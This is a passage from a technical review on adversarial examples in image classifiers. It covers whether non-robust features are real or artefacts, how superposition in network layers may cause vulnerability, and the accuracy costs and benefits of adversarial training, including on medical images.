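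Buckner uses protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes on its three-dimensional shape, to illustrate what might be at stake. In its first international prediction contest, DeepMind's original AlphaFold system beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner notes that networks may succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread over the whole chain, and speculates that these resemble non-robust features. He presents this as a supposition for the sake of argument, and it should be read as one. The work he cites on fingerprints uses patterns on proteins' surfaces to predict how they bind to other molecules, which is a different problem from folding. A pattern can also be complex, widely distributed and hard to understand without being non-robust.

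### Real but invisible to people

The fact that people cannot see a pattern is poor evidence that it is an artefact. Buckner argues that such a pattern can still be real, and uses bird vision as an example. Most people have three types of colour-detecting cell in the eye, but many birds have four, so they can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might fail to understand a mating display.

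The feather case is persuasive partly because an instrument can measure the light that the feathers reflect, without relying on any bird's eye. Some non-robust features can also be checked independently. A few lines of code can calculate the pixel average from the worked example, without a neural network. Such a check is much harder for a pattern that we know only through a network's gradients.

Even colour depends partly on the observer, but we can hardly call all colour vision an artefact for that reason. Buckner recalls the photograph of a dress that people argued about online in 2015. Some saw the dress as blue and others as gold because they unconsciously assumed different lighting, although the light from the screen was the same.

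A network can both discover and construct the same feature. The correlation between a function of the pixels and the label "dog" is a fact about the photographs, but which of the many correlated functions a network learns to compute depends on its architecture and training. Networks trained with different objectives use partly different non-robust features, so a list of a network's features reflects its design as well as its data.

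### Would the proposed tests work?

Buckner proposes several ways to find out which features are artefacts and what to do with them.

Researchers should find out which architectures and settings produce which features, as they did for the checkerboards. Some evidence already exists. Attacks exploit different frequencies in convolutional networks and transformers, and Veerabadran and colleagues found more edges in the transformers' perturbations. But a design choice can determine what a system detects without creating it. Birds see colours that humans can't because they have a fourth type of cone cell, and those colours are still real. The evidence about the checkerboards is stronger because it shows how the arithmetic of overlapping patches produces the pattern, whatever is in the picture. To make an equally strong case that a non-robust feature is an artefact, researchers would have to show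 how the network generates it from inputs that lack it.

Sociologists often have no fully trustworthy method, so they triangulate by studying the same question with several methods and putting more trust in a result that all of them produce. Similarly, a feature found in many kinds of network is less likely to be an artefact of one. Transfer between architectures is therefore evidence that non-robust features are real patterns, though the partial failure of transfer between training objectives is some evidence against this.

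Agreement between methods is evidence that a feature is real only to the extent that the methods are independent. Ten cameras with glass lenses may all show flares, and ten networks trained on the same photographs will share any artefact of the camera or the compression. Buckner acknowledges that researchers don't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features. Human vision is an unusually independent method, which makes the 52% result interesting, but the possible leakage of robust features weakens it as confirmation. Disagreement doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact either, since a method may be unable to detect it, as three-colour vision would be with the birds' plumage.

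**Causal intervention.** Scientists usually want to control things as well as predict them, so Buckner suggests asking whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world. Medicine that stops the migraine aura does not change the forest. But if biologists could produce a chosen protein fold by acting on an interaction fingerprint, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is not just an artefact.

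A positive result from an intervention test would be convincing, but a negative one means little for photographs. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, but the reading still isn't an artefact. The same applies to pixels, because the dog causes the image and not the reverse. Painting out a dog's ears in a photograph does nothing to the dog, so even ears would fail this test. Changing the pixels and observing the network's answer shows what the network uses, not whether those features are real patterns. Buckner himself thinks that requiring successful intervention may be too strict, and that some sciences can make do with patterns that hold across many situations.

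Intervening on the scene would be more informative. For example, a researcher could photograph the same dog with several cameras, or in different light, and see whether the feature stays the same or changes with the camera or light.

Philosophers of science judge explanations on several scales, including cognitive salience (how easily people can grasp the explanation), precision, factual accuracy, fit with existing theory, and non-sensitivity (how well the explanation holds up when background conditions change). Buckner suggests that a feature nobody understands might make up for its low cognitive salience with high scores on the other scales.

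This trade looks less attractive for non-robust features than for inscrutable features in general. Non-robust features can be precise and accurate, but they are sensitive to small changes. In the worked example, dimming every pixel by 2% of the brightness range reversed the pixel average, and a slightly weaker lamp could do the same without an attacker. A laboratory with closely controlled lighting might still rely on such a feature, but a system that has to work outdoors should not. These scales help a scientist decide whether to use a feature, but not whether it is an artefact.

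### An artefact for what purpose?

The word "artefact" is hard to define. In information science it often means an unwanted pattern introduced by processing. By that definition, whether a pattern is an artefact depends on who is judging it. The director J. J. Abrams filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares (one fan counted 721) to suggest a future too bright for the camera to contain. Because he wanted them there, Buckner says they are not artefacts, though a viewer could still misread a scene by mistaking a flare for a phaser beam.

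Defining artefacts by their origin avoids this dependence on taste. Abrams's flares are then still artefacts, though welcome ones. But a definition that counts anything arising from the interaction between a method and the world is too broad, because it includes every measurement, even a barometer reading or a bird's view of its mate.

Judging a pattern against a particular claim is more workable. A lens flare is good evidence of a bright light near the camera's view, but misleading as evidence of a glowing object in the scene. Similarly, the shifted-target result supports the claim that faint patterns in CIFAR-10 predict which photographs are labelled "dog". To learn about dogs from those patterns, a zoologist would also need to know that they come from the animals. The photographs taken with several cameras would test that better than another network trained on CIFAR-10.

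## How does a network store them?

A network must carry the fragile patterns it uses through the same layers as everything else it uses, and those layers have limited room. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so some of the directions that represent the classes must overlap. Several researchers have proposed that adversarial examples exploit such overlaps, in which case the weakness might lie in how the network stores features rather than in the features themselves.

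### More features than dimensions

The idea comes from a very small network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave a network a list x of n numbers, each of which stood for the strength of one feature. The network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, and each column is the direction that stores one feature. Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions. The biases b are constants that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

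Without the ReLU, such a network does best by storing the m most important features and ignoring the rest. With the ReLU, it can store more features by having them share dimensions, which is called superposition, but how many it stores depends on how sparse the features are. Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored only two features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

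*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, in which a network stores two on-or-off features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means that the first feature is on, and a negative h means that the second is on. The network makes an error only when both are on, because they cancel out. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, both are on in one input in 10,000, and a readout with a ReLU can recover 99% of the variance in each feature. Without the ReLU, the readout could recover only half, however rare the features were.

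Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, meaning that one feature spuriously activates another whose direction overlaps with its own. For directions of length one, the overlap is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A feature with strength a changes the reading of another by a times their overlap. When the feature being read is absent, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias also removes small positive interference.

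The overlaps cannot all be tiny. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of n(n − m)/m for the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of n unit vectors in m dimensions. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the sum is at least 400 over 9,900 pairs, so the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is at least 0.2 in size.

### How small activations add up

Suppose one of those 100 features responds to whiskers, and each of the other 99 overlaps with it by 0.2 or −0.2. On an ordinary image, three of the others are active at strength 0.5. Each shifts the whiskers reading up or down by 0.1, so together they raise it by at most 0.3. A bias of −0.3 cancels that, and the output is correctly zero.

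An attacker changes all 99 other features by 0.05, increasing those with a positive overlap and decreasing those with a negative one. Each change raises the whiskers reading by 0.01, for a total of 0.99. Ignoring the ordinary interference, 0.69 remains after the bias, compared with 0.70 for real whiskers at full strength.

The same arithmetic made the pixel average in the earlier example vulnerable. In that example, though, every pixel carried a little information about the class, whereas these 99 features need not be related to whiskers at all.

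The damage depends on how the budget is measured. This attack changes no feature by more than a tenth of its usual strength, but its total size, measured as the square root of its summed squares, is 0.50, more than half that of the ordinary input (0.87). If the budget capped the total size at a tenth of the input's, the attacker could raise the reading by at most 0.19, which is less than the bias subtracts. Without overlap, the limit would be 0.087. In general, when the directions are spread as evenly as possible, overlap multiplies the largest change an attacker can make to a reading by √(n/m), here √5, or about 2.2. A strong bias can offset part of this increase, but it also weakens every genuine reading.

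Elhage and colleagues measured how superposition affects a network's vulnerability to attacks capped at a tenth of the average input's size. As the features became sparser and began to overlap, the network's vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. More training data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for data this sparse. They were nevertheless hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

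### Does changing one change the other?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea much further. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions, on data that ranged from every feature always present to each present 10% of the time. Sparser data led to more features per dimension and, for the most part, to greater vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped at the point where the features formed opposite pairs. (Their printed formula for features per dimension divides by the 100 features instead of the 20 dimensions, presumably a slip.)

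Changing the sparsity changes the input data as well as the storage. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to act through. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, by adversarially training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks whose overlaps they show side by side, the ordinary network had about twice the mean interference.

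This shows that adversarial training reduces superposition in the toy model, but not that the reduction makes the network robust. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. They suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, and needed attacks 80% as large as the input to eliminate superposition.

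### Which features does adversarial training drop?

Elimadi suggested that the reduction occurs because adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store. His main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint inputs he called non-robust.

The faint features were easy for the attack to overwhelm, and ignoring them also added little to the loss. The loss is the squared error, and each "robust" feature was 30 times as strong, so it counted 900 times as much. Ignoring all 70 faint features added about a thirteenth as much to the loss as ignoring a single strong one. In classification, the effect of losing a feature depends on how well it predicts the label, and a faint feature can be the best predictor available, as the pixel average was. The experiment therefore leaves open whether adversarial training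 drops non-robust features from a classifier.

An experiment in the same paper counts against his explanation. Elimadi first trained networks on 100 features that all had the same distribution, so none was more fragile than another. Adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did at all four levels of sparsity he used, which he chose because the effect was consistent there. At low sparsity both kinds of network dropped most features, and at very high sparsity both kept them all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that ordinary training can also leave out some features from a set of equally important ones. Networks can therefore drop features even when none is more fragile than the others.

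Elimadi adds that the dropped features had the more harmful interference, while the retained ones had totals near −1, which he takes as a sign of opposite pairs. This part of the evidence is weak because the interference matrix he prints, WWᵀ, is 20 by 20 and compares dimensions. Comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. For example, if three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each pair overlaps by −0.5. These overlaps appear in WᵀW, but the off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ are all zero.

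The misprint may not reflect what he computed, since he goes on to average over individual features. But the correct matrix would not support his interpretation either. He sums each feature's signed overlaps, and in the three-direction example every feature's total is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, although no two directions are opposite. Any set of unit vectors that sums to zero gives the same total. The figure for the dropped features is even harder to interpret, because their columns in W had shrunk to a length below 0.01 and he normalised W before measuring. If he rescaled each column to length one, the figure describes the directions of columns that had almost vanished.

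Even after losing 70 features, the network had 30 left in 20 dimensions, so it still needed superposition.

### Indirect evidence from image classifiers

The features of a real image classifier are not known in advance, so researchers cannot count them and compare the number with the layer's width. Gorton and Lewis instead measured superposition indirectly, using the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. With the number of directions fixed at 8, 16 or 32 per input, the reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks. They took this as a sign of less superposition, and wrote that they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error.

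An autoencoder's reconstruction error can fall even if superposition does not change. Suppose a layer stores 20 features at right angles, so there is no superposition, and a typical image activates ten of them. An autoencoder limited to eight directions per image cannot reproduce the activations exactly. If adversarial training reduced the number of active features to six, the autoencoder could reproduce them exactly, although the layer had no superposition before or after training. There is also some doubt about what Gorton and Lewis measured, because the layer widths they report (256 to 2,048) are those of a ResNet-50, while a ResNet-18's range from 64 to 512.

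They also found that a many-step attack raised the number of active dictionary directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. One would expect the larger increase if attacks work by slightly activating many features. But an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might need more directions for any unfamiliar input, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

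A different stand-in gives a different answer. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculate each dictionary direction's share p of the total activation, and then an effective number of features:

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Adversarial training lowers F in some cases and raises it in others, although it should lower F everywhere if superposition causes vulnerability. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it cut F by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Narrowing the network to a quarter of its width removed the increase. In smaller networks, adversarial training up to doubled F on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, and one without it by pruning them.

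F isn't a direct measure of overlap either. Four directions with equal shares give F = 4, but F drops to 1.8 if their shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Adversarial training could therefore raise F just by making a network use its existing features more evenly. Still, the results count against a general rule that robust networks store fewer features, and the reconstruction errors from ImageNet are too weak as evidence to re-establish it.

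### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlaps directly. In their synthetic task, each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. A linear network must compress the inputs into m numbers and compute k class scores from them. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recalculate the true label after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true label.

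The change of a given total size that best raises the score of class k relative to class j is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where Wₑ is the table of weights that compresses the inputs, and w_k and w_j are the directions that read out the two classes. If the directions don't overlap, only the inputs for those two classes change. If they do, the attack also alters the inputs of unrelated classes, in proportion to their overlap with w_k − w_j.

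Attacks found by gradient descent matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is expected because in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is exactly this vector, with or without superposition. A more informative result is that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the compression was removed by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for two classes and 11.1% for eight.

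The same task offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks' arrangements of directions differ only by a rotation, the best attack on one is also the best attack on the other. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours were often active together, the arrangement was nearly always the same, and 98% transferred.

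Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an attack budget of 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
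|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is narrow, partly because the narrow width prevents the scores from changing independently. With a width of 2, all ten scores are weighted sums of the same two numbers.

The last column matters more for the question of cause. Widening the layer removed most of the measured overlap, yet the network remained about as easy to fool. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 20% correctly under attack at width 2 and 15% at width 10. Stevinson and colleagues cite this column as evidence that lower capacity isn't what makes the networks vulnerable. It is equally evidence that overlap between the class directions isn't the main cause in this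 network, although overlaps in earlier layers might be.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The synthetic task supports the claim that it is sufficient. The pixel average shows why it isn't necessary, since a network with a single unit that computed this average would have no overlapping features and would still fail at a budget of 0.02.

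### A rival explanation or the mechanism?

Superposition and the account by Ilyas and colleagues are partly about different things, although Gorton and Lewis's title opposes them. Ilyas and colleagues describe functions of the image, whereas interference concerns how a network represents those functions. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

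Under the standard definition, those would be two different functions. A whiskers reading with interference combines whiskers with a little of 99 other things. If the other things carry no information about the label, the reading is Goh's containment feature, a robust signal mixed with a fragile, useless one. If each is slightly informative, the reading is closer to the dense mixture that Allen-Zhu and Li found in their model.

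The shifted-target experiment, in which a network learned to recognise real deer from altered cats labelled "deer", can separate these possibilities. Gorton and Lewis say it works because attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but those circuits might be useful only for recognising other things. Suppose the first network's deer feature overlaps with features for brick, water and stripes purely because of its random starting weights. The attack adds traces of all three to a cat. A new network trained on such images learns to associate those traces with the label "deer", which doesn't help it recognise real deer. If the interference were accidental, the new network should therefore fail, but it scored 43.7%.

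The explanation works if features overlap because they occur together in the data. For example, if the deer feature overlaps with features for thin legs and forest light because these often appear in photographs of deer, the attack adds traces that are typical of deer. The new network can learn from these traces, as Ilyas and colleagues say. Interference then causes a network to respond to a fragile pattern, but the pattern is still a real property of the data.

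It is uncertain whether real overlaps have this form. In the toy models, features that often occur together tend to be at right angles, which keeps them from interfering. Features with a positive overlap would then tend to be ones that rarely occur together, and an attack that raised them would add traces that real deer photographs seldom contain. The vision transformers seem to fit this form better, because similar classes such as cat and dog had similar directions. But this result concerns whole classes in the last layer, and it didn't hold for a transformer with large-scale pretraining that Stevinson and colleagues used. That model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was near 100%, and its class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run.

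The synthetic task would allow a direct test, because its overlaps are known. Researchers could relabel the successful attacks with their target classes, train a new network on them and test it on unaltered inputs. With independent inputs, where only 5% of attacks transferred, the new network should learn nothing useful, and the attacks would count as adversarial bugs. With the ring of correlated classes, 98% of attacks transferred. If the new network failed there too, it would show that networks can share a weakness that is shaped by the data but contains no useful pattern.

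## What is gained and lost by removing them?

A network that stops using non-robust features loses whatever accuracy they provide. Mouton and colleagues measured this loss on medical images and tested whether networks that rely less on these features perform better when image quality changes.

### Five medical tasks

They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each dataset, they trained three networks with the same convolutional architecture, WRN-16-8. They trained the first on the original images, the second only on adversarial examples labelled with randomly chosen target classes, as in the random-target experiment on CIFAR-10, and the third with adversarial training. The perturbation budget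 was 4/255 throughout. All scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so a network gains no advantage from always predicting the most common class.

The network trained on relabelled adversarial examples scored 59.24% on the original PathMNIST test images, where guessing would score about 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would score 50%. It also beat guessing on the other three tasks.

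Goh showed that when targets are random, robust features can leak into the small changes. PneumoniaMNIST has two classes, and Mouton and colleagues don't specify whether an image's random target could be its true class. If the target was always the other class, the visible content contradicted the label in every training image, and the score of 81.62% is strong evidence of useful fragile patterns. If the target could also be the true class, leakage may explain part of the score.

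The table compares the ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the two tasks with the largest reported differences.

| Test images | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, adversarially trained | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.55% | 76.08% | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| Attacked, budget 4/255 | about 0% | 57.45% | about 0% | 59.00% |

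The corrupted images come from *MedMNIST-C* (2024), which imitates faults in taking and processing each type of scan with artificial distortions such as noise, blur, changed contrast and heavy file compression. OctMNIST has four classes, so the ordinary network's 27.72% is hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Based on these figures, the adversarially trained network would make fewer errors overall on PathMNIST if more than about 37% of images were corrupted in this way, and on OctMNIST if more than about 24% were.

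### Are fragile features to blame for the corruption errors?

Mouton and colleagues think so, because networks trained only on non-robust features generally lost accuracy under corruption much as ordinary networks did. But a feature that an attacker can reverse won't necessarily fail under every kind of corruption. In the worked example, slightly darkening the whole image could reverse the pixel average, but doubling the variance of each pixel's random noise would still leave it almost 4 standard deviations from the decision boundary.

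PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. The adversarially trained network was not the best under corruption on this dataset, and the network trained only on non-robust features did well. These corruptions may not disturb the dataset's non-robust features.

The study also doesn't compare its networks with ones trained directly to handle the distortions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), further training on blurred photographs improved accuracy on new blurred photographs and hardly changed it on clear ones. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with augmentation on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound. It reports better results under attack and distribution shift than six other methods, with high accuracy on unmodified images. A hospital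 that knows which faults to expect may therefore be able to handle them without losing 12 points of accuracy.

The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training also protects against changes that nobody anticipated. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50s with structural changes to photographs but not with changes in colour. Colour is one of the most likely differences between PathMNIST and another hospital's slides, because laboratories stain tissue differently.

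The study is also limited by its use of a single architecture and images of 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than those a radiologist uses. Mouton and colleagues repeated the tests on unmodified images with a budget of 8/255 and found the same pattern, though the adversarially trained networks scored slightly lower.

### Why accuracy and robustness can pull apart

Data augmentation often improves accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training does too when training images are scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits. As they added more images, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training eventually reduced accuracy.

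They proved that such a loss can be unavoidable. Their setting is the one behind the worked example, with many weak signals that an attacker can reverse and one robust input that matches the label 95% of the time. Consider two situations:

- an unmodified image from the first class whose robust input happens to be wrong, as it is for 5% of images;
- an attacked image from the second class whose robust input is right, as it is for 95% of images.

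In both situations, the weak signals look like the first class and the robust input looks like the second. The classifier can't tell the situations apart, so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one.

Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on unmodified images. Even if all its errors fall among the 5% with a wrong robust input, it misclassifies only a fifth of those. It can then be right on at most a fifth of the attacked images in the second situation, which gives 19% accuracy under attack. In general, if the robust input is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate on unmodified images is δ, then

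accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

A classifier with 96% accuracy on unmodified images could reach at most 76% under attack. One that used only the robust input would score 95% on both. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data itself. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a simple kind of transformer, even with unlimited data.

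The proof works only if the robust input is imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could use that input alone and always be right, even under attack. People recognise most photographs without relying much on non-robust features, so the robust features in photographs may be good enough in principle, and networks may just be bad at learning them. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use non-robust features that people ignore.

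Part of the measured loss also depends on how engineers set up the training. Mouton and colleagues used a method called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It splits the errors under attack into natural errors, on images that the network gets wrong anyway, and boundary errors, on images that it gets right until someone attacks them. For the adversarially trained PathMNIST network, these are about 24% and 19%. TRADES minimises

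L(f(x), y) + β × KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where δ is now the attacker's change to the image. The first term is the ordinary loss. KL measures how much the attack changes the network's list of label probabilities, and β sets how heavily that change counts.

Mouton and colleagues used β = 5 for every task. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising β from 3 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 94.35% to 93.07% and accuracy under attack from 71.31% to 70.69%. A different β might have reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training on the medical images, so the 12-point loss on PathMNIST is not a clean measure of how much the non-robust features contributed to accuracy.

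### Does the cost shrink with scale?

Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the adversarially trained networks were 7.6 points less accurate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. The average accuracy of adversarially trained networks on unmodified ImageNet images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Over the same period, the best ordinary result rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

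Bunzel's ImageNet baselines come from the original training recipes for each architecture. Ordinary networks trained with newer recipes might do better, which would widen the gap. His list also ends in 2024 and omits some of the largest efforts.

Those efforts suggest that much of the lost accuracy comes from too little training data. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of its training images that came from an image generator. With no generated images, it scored 77.2% on unmodified images and 56.9% under attack. With 90% generated images, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%, so a gain in robustness does not always require a loss of accuracy. A larger transformer trained for five times as long as their standard runs reached 95.76% and 74.97%, although the best ordinary networks score 99.5% on unmodified images.

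In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. On ImageNet, it scored 83.9% on unmodified images and 71.0% under attack, compared with 78.8% and 62.1% for the most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's list.

The smallest loss of accuracy on unmodified images was in a model that matches pictures with captions. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained such a model from the start on web images. It classified 74.8% of unmodified ImageNet photographs correctly, and 60.0% under attack. OpenAI's CLIP, an ordinary model of the same type, scored 76.6% on unmodified photographs and 0% under attack. But the robust model was larger and had more training data, which may hide some of the loss. The loss was also greater on satellite photographs, where the robust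 model scored 37.8% and CLIP 61.4%.

Few organisations can afford to train like this, so others adapt an existing model, which can lower its accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports that three passes of plain adversarial training lowered the accuracy of two place-recognition models by 9.5 and 6.9 points. A new method cut those losses to 2.2 and 1.4 points, and its most robust versions lost under 5 points. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a way to adapt models of images and text that keeps 64% to 67% accuracy on unmodified images, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier methods. These are large improvements on 2022, when Lechner, Amini and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* that the accuracy robots lost outweighed the robustness they gained by a factor of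 about ten.

Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on natural images less than it once did, but nobody has shown that the loss can be eliminated. Showing this would require comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same size, trained on the same data and tuned equally carefully. The medical networks, by contrast, were small and had no extra data, and few hospitals could collect a billion scans.

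### Reusing a network for new tasks

A network that is less accurate on its own task can still be the better starting point for another. In transfer learning (distinct from the transfer of adversarial examples), engineers train a network on a large dataset and then adapt it to a smaller one. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 new datasets.

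The researchers first froze each network and trained a simple classifier on the activations of its second-to-last layer. The adversarially trained networks had a higher average score on all 12 datasets, though some differences were tiny. They scored 95.5% against 81.3% on CIFAR-10, and 44.2% against 38.5% on photographs of aircraft. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the advantage shrank to a percentage point or less on most datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 98.7% against 97.7%, and on flowers and pets the ordinary networks were ahead by an insignificant margin. Adversarially trained networks were also better starting points for finding and outlining objects in photographs.

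The best training budget varied from a total change of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100 to about ten times less for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspect that image detail explains the difference. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over many new ones, so even small differences between classes become hard to erase. When the researchers shrank the other datasets' images to the same size before enlarging them, the networks' accuracies followed similar curves. If this explanation is right, telling aircraft models apart takes fine detail that a heavily robust network has been trained not to use, and the best network for that task has lost only its most fragile features.

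It is still unclear why the remaining features are easier to reuse, but Salman and colleagues found that among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on new tasks.

### Gradients that people can read

Adversarial training also changes what researchers see when they inspect a network. The gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel shows which pixels most affect the answer. Tsipras and colleagues found that these gradients look like noise in ordinary networks but follow edges and other visible parts of the object in adversarially trained ones. When they attacked an adversarially trained network, allowing far larger changes to the image than in training, the altered image often looked like a real member of the wrong class. Blending it with the original produced a smooth change from one class to the other.

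Mouton and colleagues compared two networks on a CT slice of a right kidney. The adversarially trained network's map concentrated on relevant anatomy and changed little after a small attack, while the ordinary network's map was noisy and changed markedly.

The maps are readable partly because the training penalises sensitivity to small, scattered changes. A readable map also does not prove that the network reasons as a doctor would. An adversarially trained network can still use a visible shortcut, such as the metal token in the X-ray example, although a doctor might at least notice the token in a readable map.

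Readable gradients also don't mean that the network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues list several studies in which images designed with adversarially trained networks influenced people's answers or the responses of other primates' brains. But in their own experiment, described earlier, such networks agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. Their explanation is that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real images and doesn't specify where the boundaries between classes should fall beyond that. Evidence is also mixed on whether adversarial training makes internal features easier to separate by reducing superposition.

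### When to keep them

Mouton and colleagues recommend keeping non-robust features when the goal is accuracy on data like the training data, and avoiding them when engineers expect the data to shift and when safety and interpretability matter most. If an attacker had access to the images, that would also be a strong reason to avoid these features, since attacks reduced the ordinary medical networks to about 0% accuracy.

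Before keeping non-robust features, a hospital needs to know that its own scans will continue to resemble the training images. A score on test images from the same collection can't show this. If a non-robust feature comes from the scanner and not the disease, it could stop predicting the disease when the hospital replaces the scanner or updates its software, and doctors might notice only after errors accumulate.

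The case for suppressing non-robust features lacks a test on real shifts in data, such as scans from a second hospital. That test should include a network trained with ordinary augmentation, which might match the benefit with fewer drawbacks. Nobody has yet shown that the clearer maps help doctors catch a network's mistakes. Mouton and colleagues suggest asking clinicians whether they would prefer a more accurate network or one that is steadier and easier to interpret, and expect that the answer could depend on the use.

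## How do researchers find out what an internal feature does?

Accuracy scores can show that a network uses non-robust features, but not which of its parts respond to them or how those parts affect the answer. To find that out, researchers have to study the network's internal features, meaning its units and the directions in its layers.

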